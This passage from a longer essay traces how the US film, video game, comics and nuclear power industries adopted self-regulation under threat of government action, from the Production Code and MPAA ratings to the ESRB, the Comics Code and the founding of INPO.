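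The Code's real sanction was the power to keep films out of the market. The major companies agreed not to distribute any film without a seal, and they also controlled the most important theatres. Koppes estimates that their chains owned only about 20% of American theatres but took 50 to 80% of the revenue, because they included most of the large city houses that showed new films first. Independent producers who relied on the majors for distribution needed the seal too, which later became an antitrust question. The $25,000 fine for releasing a film without a seal is the best-known part of the system but probably the least important. The association never collected it, and Maltby calls it window dressing, since an attempt to collect would probably have broken antitrust law.

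Mae West's *It Ain't No Sin* went through the system just as it was changing. Breen rejected the finished film on 2 June 1934. Within four days Paramount had re-edited it heavily enough to satisfy him, though Quigley worried about releasing a film with that title in the month of the reform. On 22 June, the day after the industry and the bishops had settled their agreement, New York's state censors also rejected it. Paramount made further, smaller changes, Breen granted the seal in mid-August, and the film reached theatres as *Belle of the Nineties*. State boards could still stop a film that Breen was willing to pass.

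That August, Breen told Hays he had never seen so few troublesome scripts. Later films still dealt with sex, but more indirectly, so adults could guess at what children would miss and the studio could deny having meant it. If the aim was to improve the audience's morals, the Payne Fund's findings give little reason to expect much success.

The system also protected people other than children. When Breen reviewed the script of *His Girl Friday* in 1939, he asked the studio to remove the word "lousy" and any hint that one character was a prostitute. He also warned that the drunken reporters might offend newspapers, and the studio made them sober. He objected to villainous senators and dishonest policemen as well. Because the system existed to keep legislators away, it had a strong reason to avoid annoying anyone with influence over them.

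### How the Code lost its force

The Code kept federal censors away, but it didn't settle the dispute over the majors' control of theatres. In 1938 the Justice Department sued them under antitrust law and cited the Code as one of the ways they controlled the industry. Ten years later, in *United States v. Paramount Pictures*, the Supreme Court found that the majors had illegally restrained trade, and condemned block booking. Over the following decade the majors separated their theatres from their studios. This removed most of the power to keep unapproved films out of theatres, since a theatre that no studio owned could show one if it expected to make money.

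The legal threat weakened through a different case. New York had banned *The Miracle*, an Italian film, as sacrilegious, and its American distributor, Joseph Burstyn, sued. In *Joseph Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court gave films First Amendment protection, abandoning its Mutual ruling, but said this did not mean absolute freedom to show every film everywhere. Independent Exhibitors Film Bulletin's *The Censorship Ruling* (1954) reported that the Court was by then reversing censorship rulings from New York and Ohio with little more than a reference to Burstyn. But in 1961 the Court still let Chicago require distributors to submit films in advance, and most local censorship remained workable until the Court imposed conditions on it in 1965.

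Otto Preminger tested what was left of the Code's authority in 1953 with *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy whose characters talk a lot about virginity but do little that the Code would forbid. Breen refused it a seal, and its distributor, United Artists, left the association for a time to avoid a fine. Many theatres still refused the film and three state boards banned it, but it broke box-office records where it played, according to *Censorship and Self-Regulation*. Other producers could now see that a film without a seal might make money. The case can't show whether Burstyn or Paramount mattered more, because both decisions came before it.

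Television made it more expensive for studios to follow the Code, though it changed neither the law nor their hold on theatres. Weekly cinema attendance had halved by the mid-1950s, and studios wanted subjects bold enough to bring people back. In 1956 the association revised the Code to allow films about drug addiction and abortion, within limits.

The Catholic Legion of Decency continued to press studios for changes after much of the legal threat had faded. It objected to the ending of MGM's *Tea and Sympathy* (1956), in which a teacher's wife sleeps with a student, even though the Code's staff had approved the film. MGM called its star, Deborah Kerr, back to record a more repentant speech. In 1959 a writer in *Look* magazine said the Code survived only as a "buffer" against more troublesome censors. The Motion Picture Association of America replaced it with age ratings in 1968.

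## Ratings instead of bans: films and video games

The Production Code required studios to cut whatever it forbade. Age ratings replaced it in 1968, allowing studios to release a film intact with a label that warns parents about the content. Theatres turn away children below a certain age, and adults can still see everything. No federal law requires the label or the age check. A rating usually costs a firm much less than a code, since the firm keeps its product intact and loses only some sales to minors. Video game companies chose the same arrangement in 1994, while a bill to regulate them was before the Senate.

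### The film ratings of 1968

By the mid-1960s the Code had lost much of its hold. According to Milliken's *Rate It X?*, 59% of the films in American theatres in 1966 had its seal, down from 95% before the Paramount decision. The studios were already trying out labels. Warner Bros. released *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* that year with a notice that under-18s needed a parent with them, and the film was a huge success. The number of films with a "Suggested for Mature Audiences" label rose from six to 44 in 1967. So the studios had a commercial reason to want ratings, whatever legislators did.

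Theatre owners had more to fear from the law than the studios did. By 1965 roughly 60% of films in general release faced local action, such as a boycott, an arrest or the loss of a licence, and nearly all of it was directed at theatres. The studios no longer owned the theatres, and their trade association, the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), had a policy of staying out of local censorship disputes.

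The Supreme Court then made local laws restricting which films children could see more likely. In 1965 Dallas had set up a board of nine unpaid members to classify films as suitable or unsuitable for children under 16. A theatre that knowingly let an unaccompanied child into an unsuitable film faced a fine of up to $200. On 22 April 1968, in *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. City of Dallas*, the Court struck the ordinance down because terms such as "sexual promiscuity" were too vague. But a city could fix that with more precise wording, and the justices had heard that other places were using the Dallas ordinance as a model. On the same day, in *Ginsberg v. New York*, the Court upheld a state law against selling minors sexual material that adults could lawfully buy.

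According to The Christian Century, both the city and MPAA president Jack Valenti understood the hint in the Dallas ruling. Valenti had already started work on ratings, so the rulings probably sped up the change more than they caused it.

The ratings took effect on 1 November 1968. The categories were G for general audiences, M for mature audiences (later renamed PG), R for films that children could see only with an adult, and X for films they could not see at all. Valenti saw no need for an X rating, but the theatre owners' association insisted on one to protect its members from local prosecution, as Milliken notes. The MPAA never registered X as a trademark, so other producers could give their films the rating as advertising. The MPAA added PG-13 in 1984 and replaced X with NC-17 in 1990.

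The association has protected its other labels more carefully. In March 2026 Meta agreed to limit its use of "PG-13" in connection with Instagram accounts for teenagers, according to a notice from the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA), which issues the ratings.

### Who rates films, and why theatres go along

CARA is a division of the MPAA, now called the Motion Picture Association, and is funded by fees from the producers and distributors who submit films. It has between eight and 13 raters at a time, according to Deseret News (2025). The Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) require raters to be parents with no other tie to the entertainment industry. An ordinary rater must have a child aged five to 15 when joining and can serve for up to seven years.

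The raters watch the film, fill in a preliminary ballot, and then discuss which rating most American parents would choose. They have few fixed rules. One is that a single use of a harsh sexual swearword normally means at least a PG-13 and a second use means an R, unless two thirds of the raters think parents would accept the lower rating.

A producer who dislikes the rating can cut the film and resubmit it, or appeal. The appeals board consists mainly of people from studios, theatre chains and independent distributors, and two thirds of those voting must find the rating "clearly erroneous" to change it. CARA rates 500 to 600 films a year and usually hears fewer than five appeals (CARA, 2024). The board overturned an R for *Asteroid City* in 2023 and upheld one for *The 4:30 Movie* in 2024. Appeals may be rare because producers are content with their ratings, or because cutting a few seconds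 is often easier than winning a two-thirds vote.

A rating can work somewhat like a code. *The Rise of the Rating System* (2019) points out that CARA's first raters were the men who had enforced the Production Code. An R cut attendance by an estimated 20% and an X by 50%, so producers went on negotiating with the raters over content. Law Journal Newsletters (2011) reported that NC-17 films generally could not be advertised on television before 10 p.m. and that some theatres were reluctant to show them.

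The association's members must submit every film they release in theatres. Other distributors may release films without a rating, and theatres decide whether to check ages. About 85% of theatres used the ratings in the late 1990s, according to *Motion Picture Ratings in the United States*, a defence of the system by Mosk, then CARA's chairman. A theatre loses a sale whenever it turns a teenager away, but in 1968 that loss was small compared with the benefit of being able to show a prosecutor or a city council that it restricted admission.

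Some government film boards continued to operate long after the industry introduced its ratings. MPAA's *G Is for Golden* (2018) records that Maryland kept its censorship board until 1981 and Dallas kept its classification board until 1993. In 1999, after the shootings at Columbine High School, the theatre owners joined President Clinton to announce that they would ask young people for photo identification at R-rated films.

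### The game companies' deadline

In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herbert Kohl held a hearing on violent video games. The hearing focused on *Mortal Kombat*, in which the winner of a fight could tear out the loser's spine, and *Night Trap*, which used filmed actors to show attacks on young women. Nintendo and Sega were the two leading console makers. Nintendo, which approved every game for its machines, had made the publisher remove the blood from *Mortal Kombat*. Sega had allowed the blood and put its own age rating on the box.

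Sega's version sold better, so Nintendo's restraint was losing it sales. But Sega's ratings covered only games for its own machines, and parents could hardly learn a different system for each console. At the hearing, executives from the two companies attacked each other's conduct, which did neither much good. A common rating would help both. Nintendo could stop losing sales to Sega, and Sega would no longer be the only company labeling some of its games unfit for children. The version of *Mortal Kombat II* released for Nintendo's console in 1994 kept the blood.

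The senators introduced the *Video Game Rating Act of 1994* (U.S. Senate, 1994) on 3 February 1994. Under the bill, the president would appoint a five-member commission, with no more than three members from one party. For a year the commission would help the industry develop a voluntary system. If it then found the system inadequate, it could require manufacturers and sellers to inform buyers about violence and sex in games. If it found the system adequate, it would report this to the president and shut down 90 days later. In any case it would close by the end of 1996.

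The companies would therefore have had a deadline for avoiding regulation. The threat was fairly mild, because the commission could have required warnings but could not have banned a game or stopped a shop from selling it to a child. Companies that met to agree on guidelines would also have been exempt from antitrust law, unless the result was a boycott.

A House version had 19 cosponsors from both parties, according to ProPublica's *H.R.3785*. Lieberman and Kohl said they would withdraw their plan if the companies policed themselves. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the threat sent Nintendo, Sega and others "scrambling" to design labels, which they then agreed to merge into one system. The console-game publishers could not agree with the makers of computer games, who wanted developers to rate their own products by questionnaire.

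At a hearing on 29 July, the senators praised the console publishers' plan and criticised the other plan, Supermarket News reported. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) opened that September. Congress never passed the bill, so the one-year period never began. The industry had presented a system less than six months after the bill was introduced.

### How the game board enforces its ratings

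Unlike a film, a game can take 50 hours to finish and may turn out differently each time, so the ESRB's raters rely on the publisher, who fills in a questionnaire and sends a video that must include the most extreme material. The raters then recommend a category. The main ones are E for everyone, T for teenagers, M for 17 and over, and AO for adults only. For most games sold only as downloads, the answers to a questionnaire determine the rating automatically, and staff check some of these ratings later.

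A publisher that conceals material risks a fine of up to $1 million. In *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009), the Federal Trade Commission judged the ESRB's code the strongest of those in film, music and games, and noted that the board backed it with fines. But publishers pay these fines mostly to keep their ratings. Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft don't allow unrated games on their consoles, and large shops generally won't stock them. This gives the board power to exclude games, much as the Production Code could keep films out of theatres. An AO rating is close to a ban, since the console makers refuse those games too.

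The power is weaker where nobody controls distribution. A developer can sell a computer game online without an ESRB rating. In 2009, the FTC found that most wireless carriers and content providers did not use the board's ratings for phone games.

### The undercover shoppers

In September 2000 the FTC reported that all three industries had routinely advertised violent products to children who were too young for them under the industries' own labels. Within 16 days the MPAA's member companies gave the Senate a 12-point plan to improve their conduct. Some senators still wanted a law, and in 2001 they proposed one that would let the FTC act against companies that marketed adult-rated products to children.

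Valenti (2001), in *The film industry's voluntary movie rating system and why it has endured*, told the Senate that a proposed bill would fine companies up to $11,000 a day for each violation but exempt unrated films. He argued that no sane producer would then keep submitting films for rating. Valenti was paid to oppose such bills, but his objection is a good one, because a law that punishes only the firms that join a code gives all of them a reason to leave.

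The FTC also began sending children aged 13 to 16 into shops and theatres without a parent to see what they could buy. FTC (2007) gives the results of the first four surveys, and later releases continue the series. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated games | 85 | 78 | 69 | 42 | 20 | 20 | 13 | 13 |
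| R-rated cinema tickets | 46 | 48 | 36 | 39 | 35 | 28 | 33 | 24 |
| R-rated DVDs | – | – | 81 | 71 | about 50 | 54 | 38 | 30 |
| Music with a parental advisory | 85 | 90 | 83 | 76 | 56 | 72 | 64 | 47 |

The 2010–11 survey covered only 278 attempts to buy games and 264 to buy cinema tickets, judging by the counts for each chain in FTC (2011), so the percentages could be off by four to six points by chance. That could explain the rise in ticket sales from 28% to 33%, but not the fall in game sales from 85% to 13%.

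Shops enforced age ratings more strictly for games than for DVDs, even within the same chain. In 2012 Target refused all 37 children who tried to buy an M-rated game but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of those who asked, according to the FTC. The staff and customers were presumably much the same, so the chain's general attitude to children can't explain the gap. The game industry did more than the film industry to help shops enforce its ratings. The ESRB runs a council of retailers and sends undercover shoppers to members' shops twice a year, and by 2009 nearly all the game retailers the FTC surveyed had tills that prompted cashiers to ask for identification.

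State laws may also have helped reduce game sales to minors, which fell fastest between 2003 and 2008, when several states were passing laws against selling violent games to children. The surveys can't separate the effect of those laws from that of the ESRB's audits or the embarrassment of appearing in a federal report. In 2009 the FTC singled out Toys "R" Us for refusing only 56% of the children who asked for M-rated games, and in the next survey the chain refused 90%.

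Large companies generally enforced the ratings better than small ones. In the survey where 42% of attempts to buy games succeeded, the success rate was 35% at national sellers and 63% at regional or local ones, according to an earlier FTC release. In 2010–11, AMC cinemas sold tickets to 11% of the children, while the smaller chains that the FTC grouped as "other" sold them to 49%. This fits the idea that big firms have more to lose from a new law, though they can also afford better training and tills.

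The surveys measured only sales to unaccompanied minors. A child whom a shop turns away can ask an older brother to buy the game or use a gift card online, and many parents knowingly buy M-rated games for their children. The FTC also did not test whether children who played fewer violent games behaved better. The fall from 85% to 13% shows excellent compliance with the code, but it is not evidence that the code prevented harm.

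### Drift, secrecy and hidden content

Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of the Harvard School of Public Health reported in 2004 that violence, sex and profanity had increased among films with the same rating over the previous decade. CARA can defend this under its rules, which require raters to reflect parents' current views, and those views change. In a 2022 survey of 1,500 parents, 84% found the ratings accurate, according to Deseret News. But parents probably get some of their sense of what is normal from recent films, so standards could loosen gradually for years without many parents objecting.

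Studios bypassed the rating system more simply by releasing DVDs of R-rated and PG-13 films with extra material that CARA had never rated. The FTC found in 2009 that these unrated versions outsold the rated ones by as much as eight to one.

CARA keeps the names of its ordinary raters secret to protect them from pressure by studios and the public. A private detective hired for the 2006 documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* set out to identify them, and the next year the MPAA published the names of the three senior raters. The MPAA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, called the charge of secrecy a "misperception" in an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *Famously secretive, MPAA pulls back the curtain on ratings* (2018). Protecting raters from the studios is reasonable, but the ballots and appeal hearings are confidential as well, so an independent producer who suspects the raters of favouring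 big studios has no good way to check. Mosk denied any such favouritism, and noted that the public doesn't learn which rating a film had before its producer edited it.

The ESRB relied on publishers to disclose what was in their games, and in 2005 this failed publicly. A player released a modification for *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* that unlocked a crude sex scene the developers had disabled but left on the disc. The raters had never seen it. The ESRB changed the game's rating from M to AO, and major retailers stopped selling it until the publisher, Take-Two, could supply a version without the scene. This penalty was severe enough to make other publishers careful. The board then required publishers to disclose such locked content too.

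### After the threat receded

California passed a law in 2005 against selling or renting violent games to minors. The U.S. Supreme Court struck it down 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The Court held that games have the same free-speech protection as books and films, and that California had not shown that violent games harm children. It was also persuaded in part by the industry's voluntary ratings, which were meant to satisfy legislators and already did much of what the state wanted for parents.

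Shops sold M-rated games to 13% of the children in the survey that ended in January 2011, five months before the decision, and to 13% again in the spring of 2012. This suggests that fear of such laws was not the only thing sustaining the ESRB. A year is a short time, and the FTC was still monitoring sales, but the board was still operating well over a decade later.

The most likely reason is that by 2011 a publisher would have lost more by leaving the system than by staying in it. The console makers and shops had built the ratings into their own rules, and a publisher could not sell a game on a console without one. For most games, getting a rating takes a fee and some paperwork. In the condition for joining a code, c was so small that the industry no longer needed much of a threat to justify complying. The music industry had the same constitutional protection, but it had no equivalent of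 the console makers, and it declined to adopt rules against marketing its labelled records to children. In 2012, shops were still selling those records to nearly half of the children who tried to buy them.

The industry also still faced some legal risk. Justice Samuel Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts agreed only with the result in *Brown*, and thought a more carefully drafted law might survive. Because the majority had relied partly on the ratings, abandoning them would have strengthened the next legislature's case.

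Loot boxes show how the industry regulates itself when restraint would cost it more money. A loot box is a package of random virtual items that a player can often buy with real money, and critics compare it to a slot machine. In 2017 the ESRB said that it didn't regard loot boxes as gambling, because the player always receives something. After senators took an interest, it added a label for in-game purchases in 2018 and, in 2020, a more specific one for purchases that include random items. As of 2025 neither label raised a game's age rating, so a game rated suitable for young children could still sell loot boxes. Defenders say that the labels inform parents, who can block spending through the console's controls. But loot boxes bring in a lot of money, and a higher age rating would threaten that income in a way that a label about blood never did.

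The government has begun to act on loot boxes itself. In January 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with the company behind *Genshin Impact*, which the ESRB rates T. The company agreed to pay $20 million and to stop selling loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent. The FTC based its case on children's privacy and on misleading claims about prizes and their cost, so the protection that *Brown* gave violent content was little help to the company.

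## Threats the state may not lawfully carry out: the Comics Code

A threat of legislation can change an industry even when a court would strike the law down. In October 1954 American comic-book publishers adopted a code that banned vampires, required good to triumph in every story and forbade artists to exaggerate women's figures. Courts would almost certainly have struck down a law imposing the same rules, and the senators then investigating the industry said they opposed censorship. Two publishers still printed the code's seal on their covers at the start of 2011.

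### A law the courts would probably reject

In *Winters v. New York* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a bookseller's conviction under an old New York law against magazines made up mainly of "deeds of bloodshed, lust or crime". One of his titles was *Headquarters Detective*. The justices saw no value to society in such magazines but gave them as much protection as "the best of literature". They also found the law too vague for a seller to know what it prohibited.

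The ruling did not rule out a better-drafted law, since the Court accepted that states could try to reduce incentives to crime. That year a national association of prosecutors called for laws against selling objectionable comics to minors. Some communities passed ordinances, and schoolchildren burned piles of comics in Spencer, West Virginia, and Binghamton, New York.

Los Angeles County tried to avoid vagueness by defining the banned comics precisely. Its ordinance set a penalty of up to six months in jail for selling a child a comic that depicted a listed crime in five or more drawings. In *Katzev v. County of Los Angeles* (1959), the California Supreme Court struck the ordinance down because the county had not shown that crime comics in general posed a clear and present danger. The definition also covered a story in which Bugs Bunny steals diamonds, but exempted gory comics about real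 murders.

That decision came almost five years after the publishers had adopted their code, and the delay helps explain why they didn't wait for the courts. In the earlier example, a law would cost each firm 100. Suppose a court has a three in four chance of striking the law down, but only after it has cost the firm 40 in lost sales and legal fees. The law's expected cost, once passed, is then (0.25 × 100) + (0.75 × 40) = 55. A code that cuts the chance of the law passing from 60% to 10% is therefore worth 27.5 to the firm, instead of 50.

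The constitution therefore removes almost half the code's value. A publisher would no longer gain by joining if the code cost it 30. A publisher of funny-animal stories has little to cut, so the code might cost it only 5, and it would still gain by joining. A horror publisher that joined could lose its whole business.

### The code that failed

The industry had tried to regulate itself once before. In July 1948 some publishers formed an association with a six-point code and a seal. Only 12 major publishers joined, and they produced a third of the comics, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955).

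Dell, which published Bugs Bunny and the Lone Ranger, stayed out of the association. Its comics were already mild, so it wasn't free-riding in the usual sense. A Dell vice president testified that crime publishers would have used Dell as an umbrella, because their comics would have carried the same seal. Other publishers left because they didn't want to be associated with the other members or follow its standards. By 1950 the association had stopped reviewing comics, but its remaining members still printed "Conforms to the Comics Code" on their covers. Some of the crime and horror comics that senators later examined carried those words.

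### Wertham and the hearings

Between 1950 and 1953 the number of comic book titles rose from about 300 to more than 650. By the spring of 1954 crime and horror made up roughly a fifth of the output.

Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist, campaigned for a ban on selling comics to children. He argued that children imitated what they read and became less sensitive to violence. According to the comics historian Amy Kiste Nyberg, his testimony to legislators had produced no law, so he took his case to the public in *Seduction of the Innocent*, published in spring 1954. A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held three days of hearings on comics in New York that April and June.

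The best-remembered witness was William Gaines, whose company, EC, published *Tales from the Crypt* and *The Vault of Horror*. Senator Estes Kefauver pressed him about a cover that showed a severed head and a bloody axe, and Gaines said it was in good taste for a horror comic. The exchange made the front page of the *New York Times*.

The publishers adopted their new code five months before the subcommittee's report came out in March 1955, so the code was a response to the hearings and the local campaigns. The report flatly rejected government censorship. It pointed to Canada, which had outlawed crime comics in 1949. Crime comics almost vanished from newsstands there within a year or so, but sex magazines took their place and the crime comics later returned.

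The senators wanted the industry to screen comics itself, and considered who in the trade could do it. A city newsdealer might stock 1,000 titles and had no time to read them. The roughly 1,350 wholesale outlets were too many to act as censors. But only 13 national distributors handled comics, and they often financed publishers with advances. The Senate Judiciary Committee therefore assigned them "a major responsibility", second to that of the publishers.

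The report also called for industry standards to go further than a law could, by removing anything that might harm children, without waiting for proof. It warned that if the new code failed, "other ways and means must- and will- be found", but didn't specify them.

One of the threats against the comics industry could have been lawful. Some newsdealers had complained that wholesalers withheld popular magazines from anyone who refused crime comics, and the subcommittee referred the matter to the Attorney General as a possible antitrust violation. Like block booking in the film industry, withholding magazines in this way was a commercial practice that the government could attack without censoring anything.

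### What the code required

The new trade association, the Comics Magazine Association of America, chose John Goldwater of Archie Comics as its president. It hired Charles Murphy, a former New York magistrate, to run the Comics Code Authority. Publishers had to submit each comic before printing it, and Murphy's reviewers could demand changes or refuse the seal.

The code had 41 provisions. Many went well beyond crime and horror:

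- Stories could not create sympathy for criminals or disrespect for policemen, judges and other officials.
- Titles could not include "horror" or "terror", and "crime" could not appear alone on a cover.
- Zombies, vampires, ghouls, cannibals and werewolves were off limits.
- Love stories had to stress the sanctity of marriage, and no story could present divorce as desirable.
- Writers were to avoid excessive slang and use good grammar where possible.

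A final catch-all clause prohibited anything contrary to the code's "spirit and intent". The Supreme Court had rejected New York's law for vagueness, but that objection does not apply to a private association.

The seal mattered because wholesalers refused comics without it, except those from Dell and Classics Illustrated. Such a refusal was very damaging because a publisher normally had to print at least 300,000 copies of an issue and sell about 65% of them to break even, judging by the figures in the Senate report. Each of the country's 100,000 or so newsdealers therefore had to sell about two copies on average. If wholesalers serving half of those dealers refused a comic, the rest would have to sell about four copies each.

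Wholesalers and dealers could also be prosecuted under local laws. The New York case began with a bookseller's prosecution, and the Los Angeles ordinance punished anyone who sold or circulated the comics it banned. A wholesaler lost little by refusing comics without a seal, since it had hundreds of other titles to deliver, and the refusal gave it an answer to an angry parent or a prosecutor.

### The end of EC's comics

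Gaines refused at first to join the association. He gave in when wholesalers would not carry his comics, but he soon fell out with Murphy over a science-fiction story. Nyberg has found at least three versions of the dispute. Gaines said that Murphy had rejected a picture of a black astronaut with sweat on his face, citing the rule against racial ridicule, and had backed down when Gaines threatened to sue. In another version, Gaines never got approval and printed the story with the seal anyway. Gaines's business manager recalled that the problem was thinking robots, which offended Murphy's religious belief that only humans can think.

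Gaines resigned on 25 October 1955, one day before the code's first anniversary. He closed his comics line but kept *Mad*, which he now published as a magazine, a format the Authority did not cover.

Several other publishers closed in the 1950s. The Senate report counted 676 titles in the spring of 1954, and by common estimates roughly 250 were left two years later. The code probably caused only part of this decline. Nyberg also blames distribution problems and competition from television, and publishers had started dropping crime and horror titles before the code took effect. Still, the code hurt some firms far more than others, and it left the survivors with fewer competitors.

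### What Wertham's files showed

The Library of Congress opened Wertham's papers in 2010. Carol Tilley, a library scholar at the University of Illinois, told Boing Boing (2013) that she went there to look for letters from librarians. By the end of the first day, she had noticed that his sources didn't match his book.

Tilley's article, *Seducing the Innocent* (Tilley 2012), reported that Wertham had changed children's ages, distorted their words and left out other likely causes of their behaviour, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW! Library prof bops doc who K.O.’d comic book industry*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wertham, Fredric* quotes a passage in which she also accuses him of fabricating evidence. Some of his evidence was unaltered. Nyberg thinks it unfair to dismiss him as a failed social scientist, because he argued from psychiatric practice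 and chose anecdotes for a popular audience. That may excuse his lack of statistics, but not his changes to what patients said.

The senators also consulted experts other than Wertham, most of whom thought crime comics might do harm, and their report quoted a critic who called Wertham's theory simple-minded. If his case notes had been honest, the code might still have been adopted, but the danger would have looked less certain. No one involved in writing the code had much reason to check the evidence. The subcommittee admitted that research was thin and said that children could not wait for more. The publishers wanted the controversy to end, and adopting a code was quicker than waiting for a study. The California judges, by contrast, examined the evidence themselves and found no close link between crime comics in general and delinquency.

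Private rules adopted in alarm can therefore avoid the scrutiny of evidence that a law would face, and they can also last longer than the evidence for them. Tilley published her findings a year after the code ended.

### Why the code lasted until 2011

The code changed little until 1971, when the association relaxed its rules on crime and sex and allowed horror again. Marvel had asked permission to publish a Spider-Man story about drug abuse. The association refused but began a review, and its new code included rules for depicting drugs. Marvel ran the story without the seal. At a special meeting, the other members reprimanded the company, which promised not to do it again.

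By then the threat of legislation had largely faded, but the wholesalers still wanted the seal, so any publisher that left would have risked its place on the newsstands whatever Congress did. The code also placed little burden on its remaining members. By the late 1970s only Archie, Marvel, Harvey and DC were active in the association, and they had built their businesses on comics that could pass review. In this respect the seal resembled the video-game ratings.

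The code weakened when another sales route opened. Specialist distributors began taking orders directly from comic shops, and neither they nor the shops insisted on the seal. New publishers could sell comics for adults, and even members of the association set up separate imprints to avoid review.

In 1982 the association's members began discussing another revision of the code, partly because they had almost run out of printed copies of the 1971 version. DC called that version an embarrassment and considered dropping the seal, while Archie and Marvel were content to keep the old rules. They compromised in 1989 on broad public principles and detailed guidelines that the association kept secret. Marvel left in 2001 and rated its own comics. DC and Archie dropped the seal in 2011. As the association dissolved, it gave the seal to the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, a free-speech charity, according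 to the fund's *The Comics Code*.

### Persuasion and coercion

Nine years after the hearings, the Supreme Court considered a case of more direct pressure on distributors. A Rhode Island commission had sent them lists of books and magazines it judged unsuitable for young people. In its notices, the commission asked for cooperation, mentioned that the police had the lists, and reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to see what they had done. One distributor withdrew the listed titles, and four publishers sued.

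In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held this system unconstitutional. The commission could not punish anyone itself, but distributors reasonably took its notices as threats. Publishers got no hearing before their titles went on the list and had no way to appeal to a court. The state conceded that some of the titles were not legally obscene.

The Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The gun group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's after a school shooting and offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a speaker as forcefully as they like and urge others to cut ties, but may not use the power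 of their office to make a third party suppress or punish that speaker.

Lower courts usually consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat of punishment, so making one is not in itself a defence.

The NRA's win on the principle didn't help it much. Insurance Business' *NRA loses First Amendment appeal as court shields NY regulator* reports that an appeals court later gave Vullo immunity from damages because earlier cases had dealt with pressure on expressive activities such as publishing, not on underwriting. In February 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. A comics publisher in a similar position would have had a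 stronger claim, since distributing comics is itself expression.

### Would the 1954 hearings pass the test?

The publishers felt threatened, and the subcommittee vaguely warned of consequences when it referred to "other ways and means." The case for coercion is weaker on the senators' power, because they could summon Gaines and embarrass him but couldn't fine him or close his company. A new law would have needed the approval of both houses and the president, and a court could have reviewed it. The senators also said repeatedly that they didn't want censorship. Judges would therefore probably treat the hearings as persuasion. Even if they didn't, the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in hearings.

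Contacts with officials who could prosecute deserve more suspicion. Two weeks after the publishers adopted the code, the attorney general of Texas met Murphy in New York to discuss self-censorship, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan*. A friendly meeting is not a threat, but if a prosecutor had told a Texas wholesaler which comics to drop, he would have been doing much the same thing as the Rhode Island commission.

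Critics of such pressure argue that it lets officials get round the constitution. Sperry and Lehmann (2024), in *Vullo and the Dangers of Government Coercion Over Speech*, warn that officials can use even valid regulatory powers to obtain what they could not lawfully demand. The Comics Code supports their concern. Gaines had no statute to challenge, and Nyberg notes that there is little legal recourse against industry-wide self-regulation. The code also restricted more than Wertham's proposed ban would have done. Adults could still have bought horror comics under a law against selling them to children, but the code required every approved comic to be suitable for the youngest readers.

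The opposing argument is that a free country can't forbid senators to complain about comics. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends journalists, has warned courts that too broad a definition of coercion could itself discourage protected speech. Publishers are free to adopt standards, and wholesalers are free to refuse a product. Parents could also put pressure on the trade without the Senate, as citizens in Hartford, Connecticut, had done when they cleaned up their newsstands with the help of a local newspaper.

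Whether Gaines had a constitutional complaint depends on why the wholesalers refused comics without the seal. If they were responding to customers, he lost his business to public opinion, and the Constitution offers no protection against that. If they feared the police, officials had achieved through wholesalers what the Supreme Court had stopped New York from doing to a bookseller. Both motives were probably present, and wholesalers did not have to say which mattered more.

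## How the US nuclear operators' institute inspects, ranks and disciplines its members

The American government could lawfully close any nuclear power plant in the country, whereas senators could only hint at what might happen to comics publishers. Every commercial reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1979 the utilities that ran the reactors set up their own inspector, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but the NRC kept its powers, so INPO never replaced public rules. Its founders wanted it to make plants safer and to limit the government's control over how utilities managed them.

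### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and part of its core melted. *Three Mile Island* (Walker 2004) explains that the reactor did not release large amounts of radiation, but the accident badly frightened the public. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant, had opened in theatres 12 days earlier.

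President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny. It reported that autumn that the industry had to change its attitude to safety dramatically. The commission wanted strict government standards, but warned that a plant could meet every government requirement and still be unsafe. The industry therefore also had to "set and police its own standards of excellence".

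The utilities started planning INPO in the spring, before the Kemeny Commission issued its report, although the institute wasn't founded until about two months after the report. John Selby, the head of a Michigan utility, described the plan in *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, a talk he gave just as the report was coming out. He said that eight senior utility executives had formed a committee in April to direct the response to the accident, and that a second industry committee then recommended an institute for plant operations. By the time of his talk, the founders had settled the institute's aims and expected it to need a staff of about 200.

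INPO's founders explained why they had created it at a public meeting in March 1980, recorded in the NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). William Lee, INPO's chairman and the president of Duke Power, admitted that utilities had treated safety as a matter of complying with regulations, and that the Three Mile Island accident had taught them otherwise. They also now understood that they depended on one another, because if one company had a serious accident, the others might lose the chance to use nuclear power.

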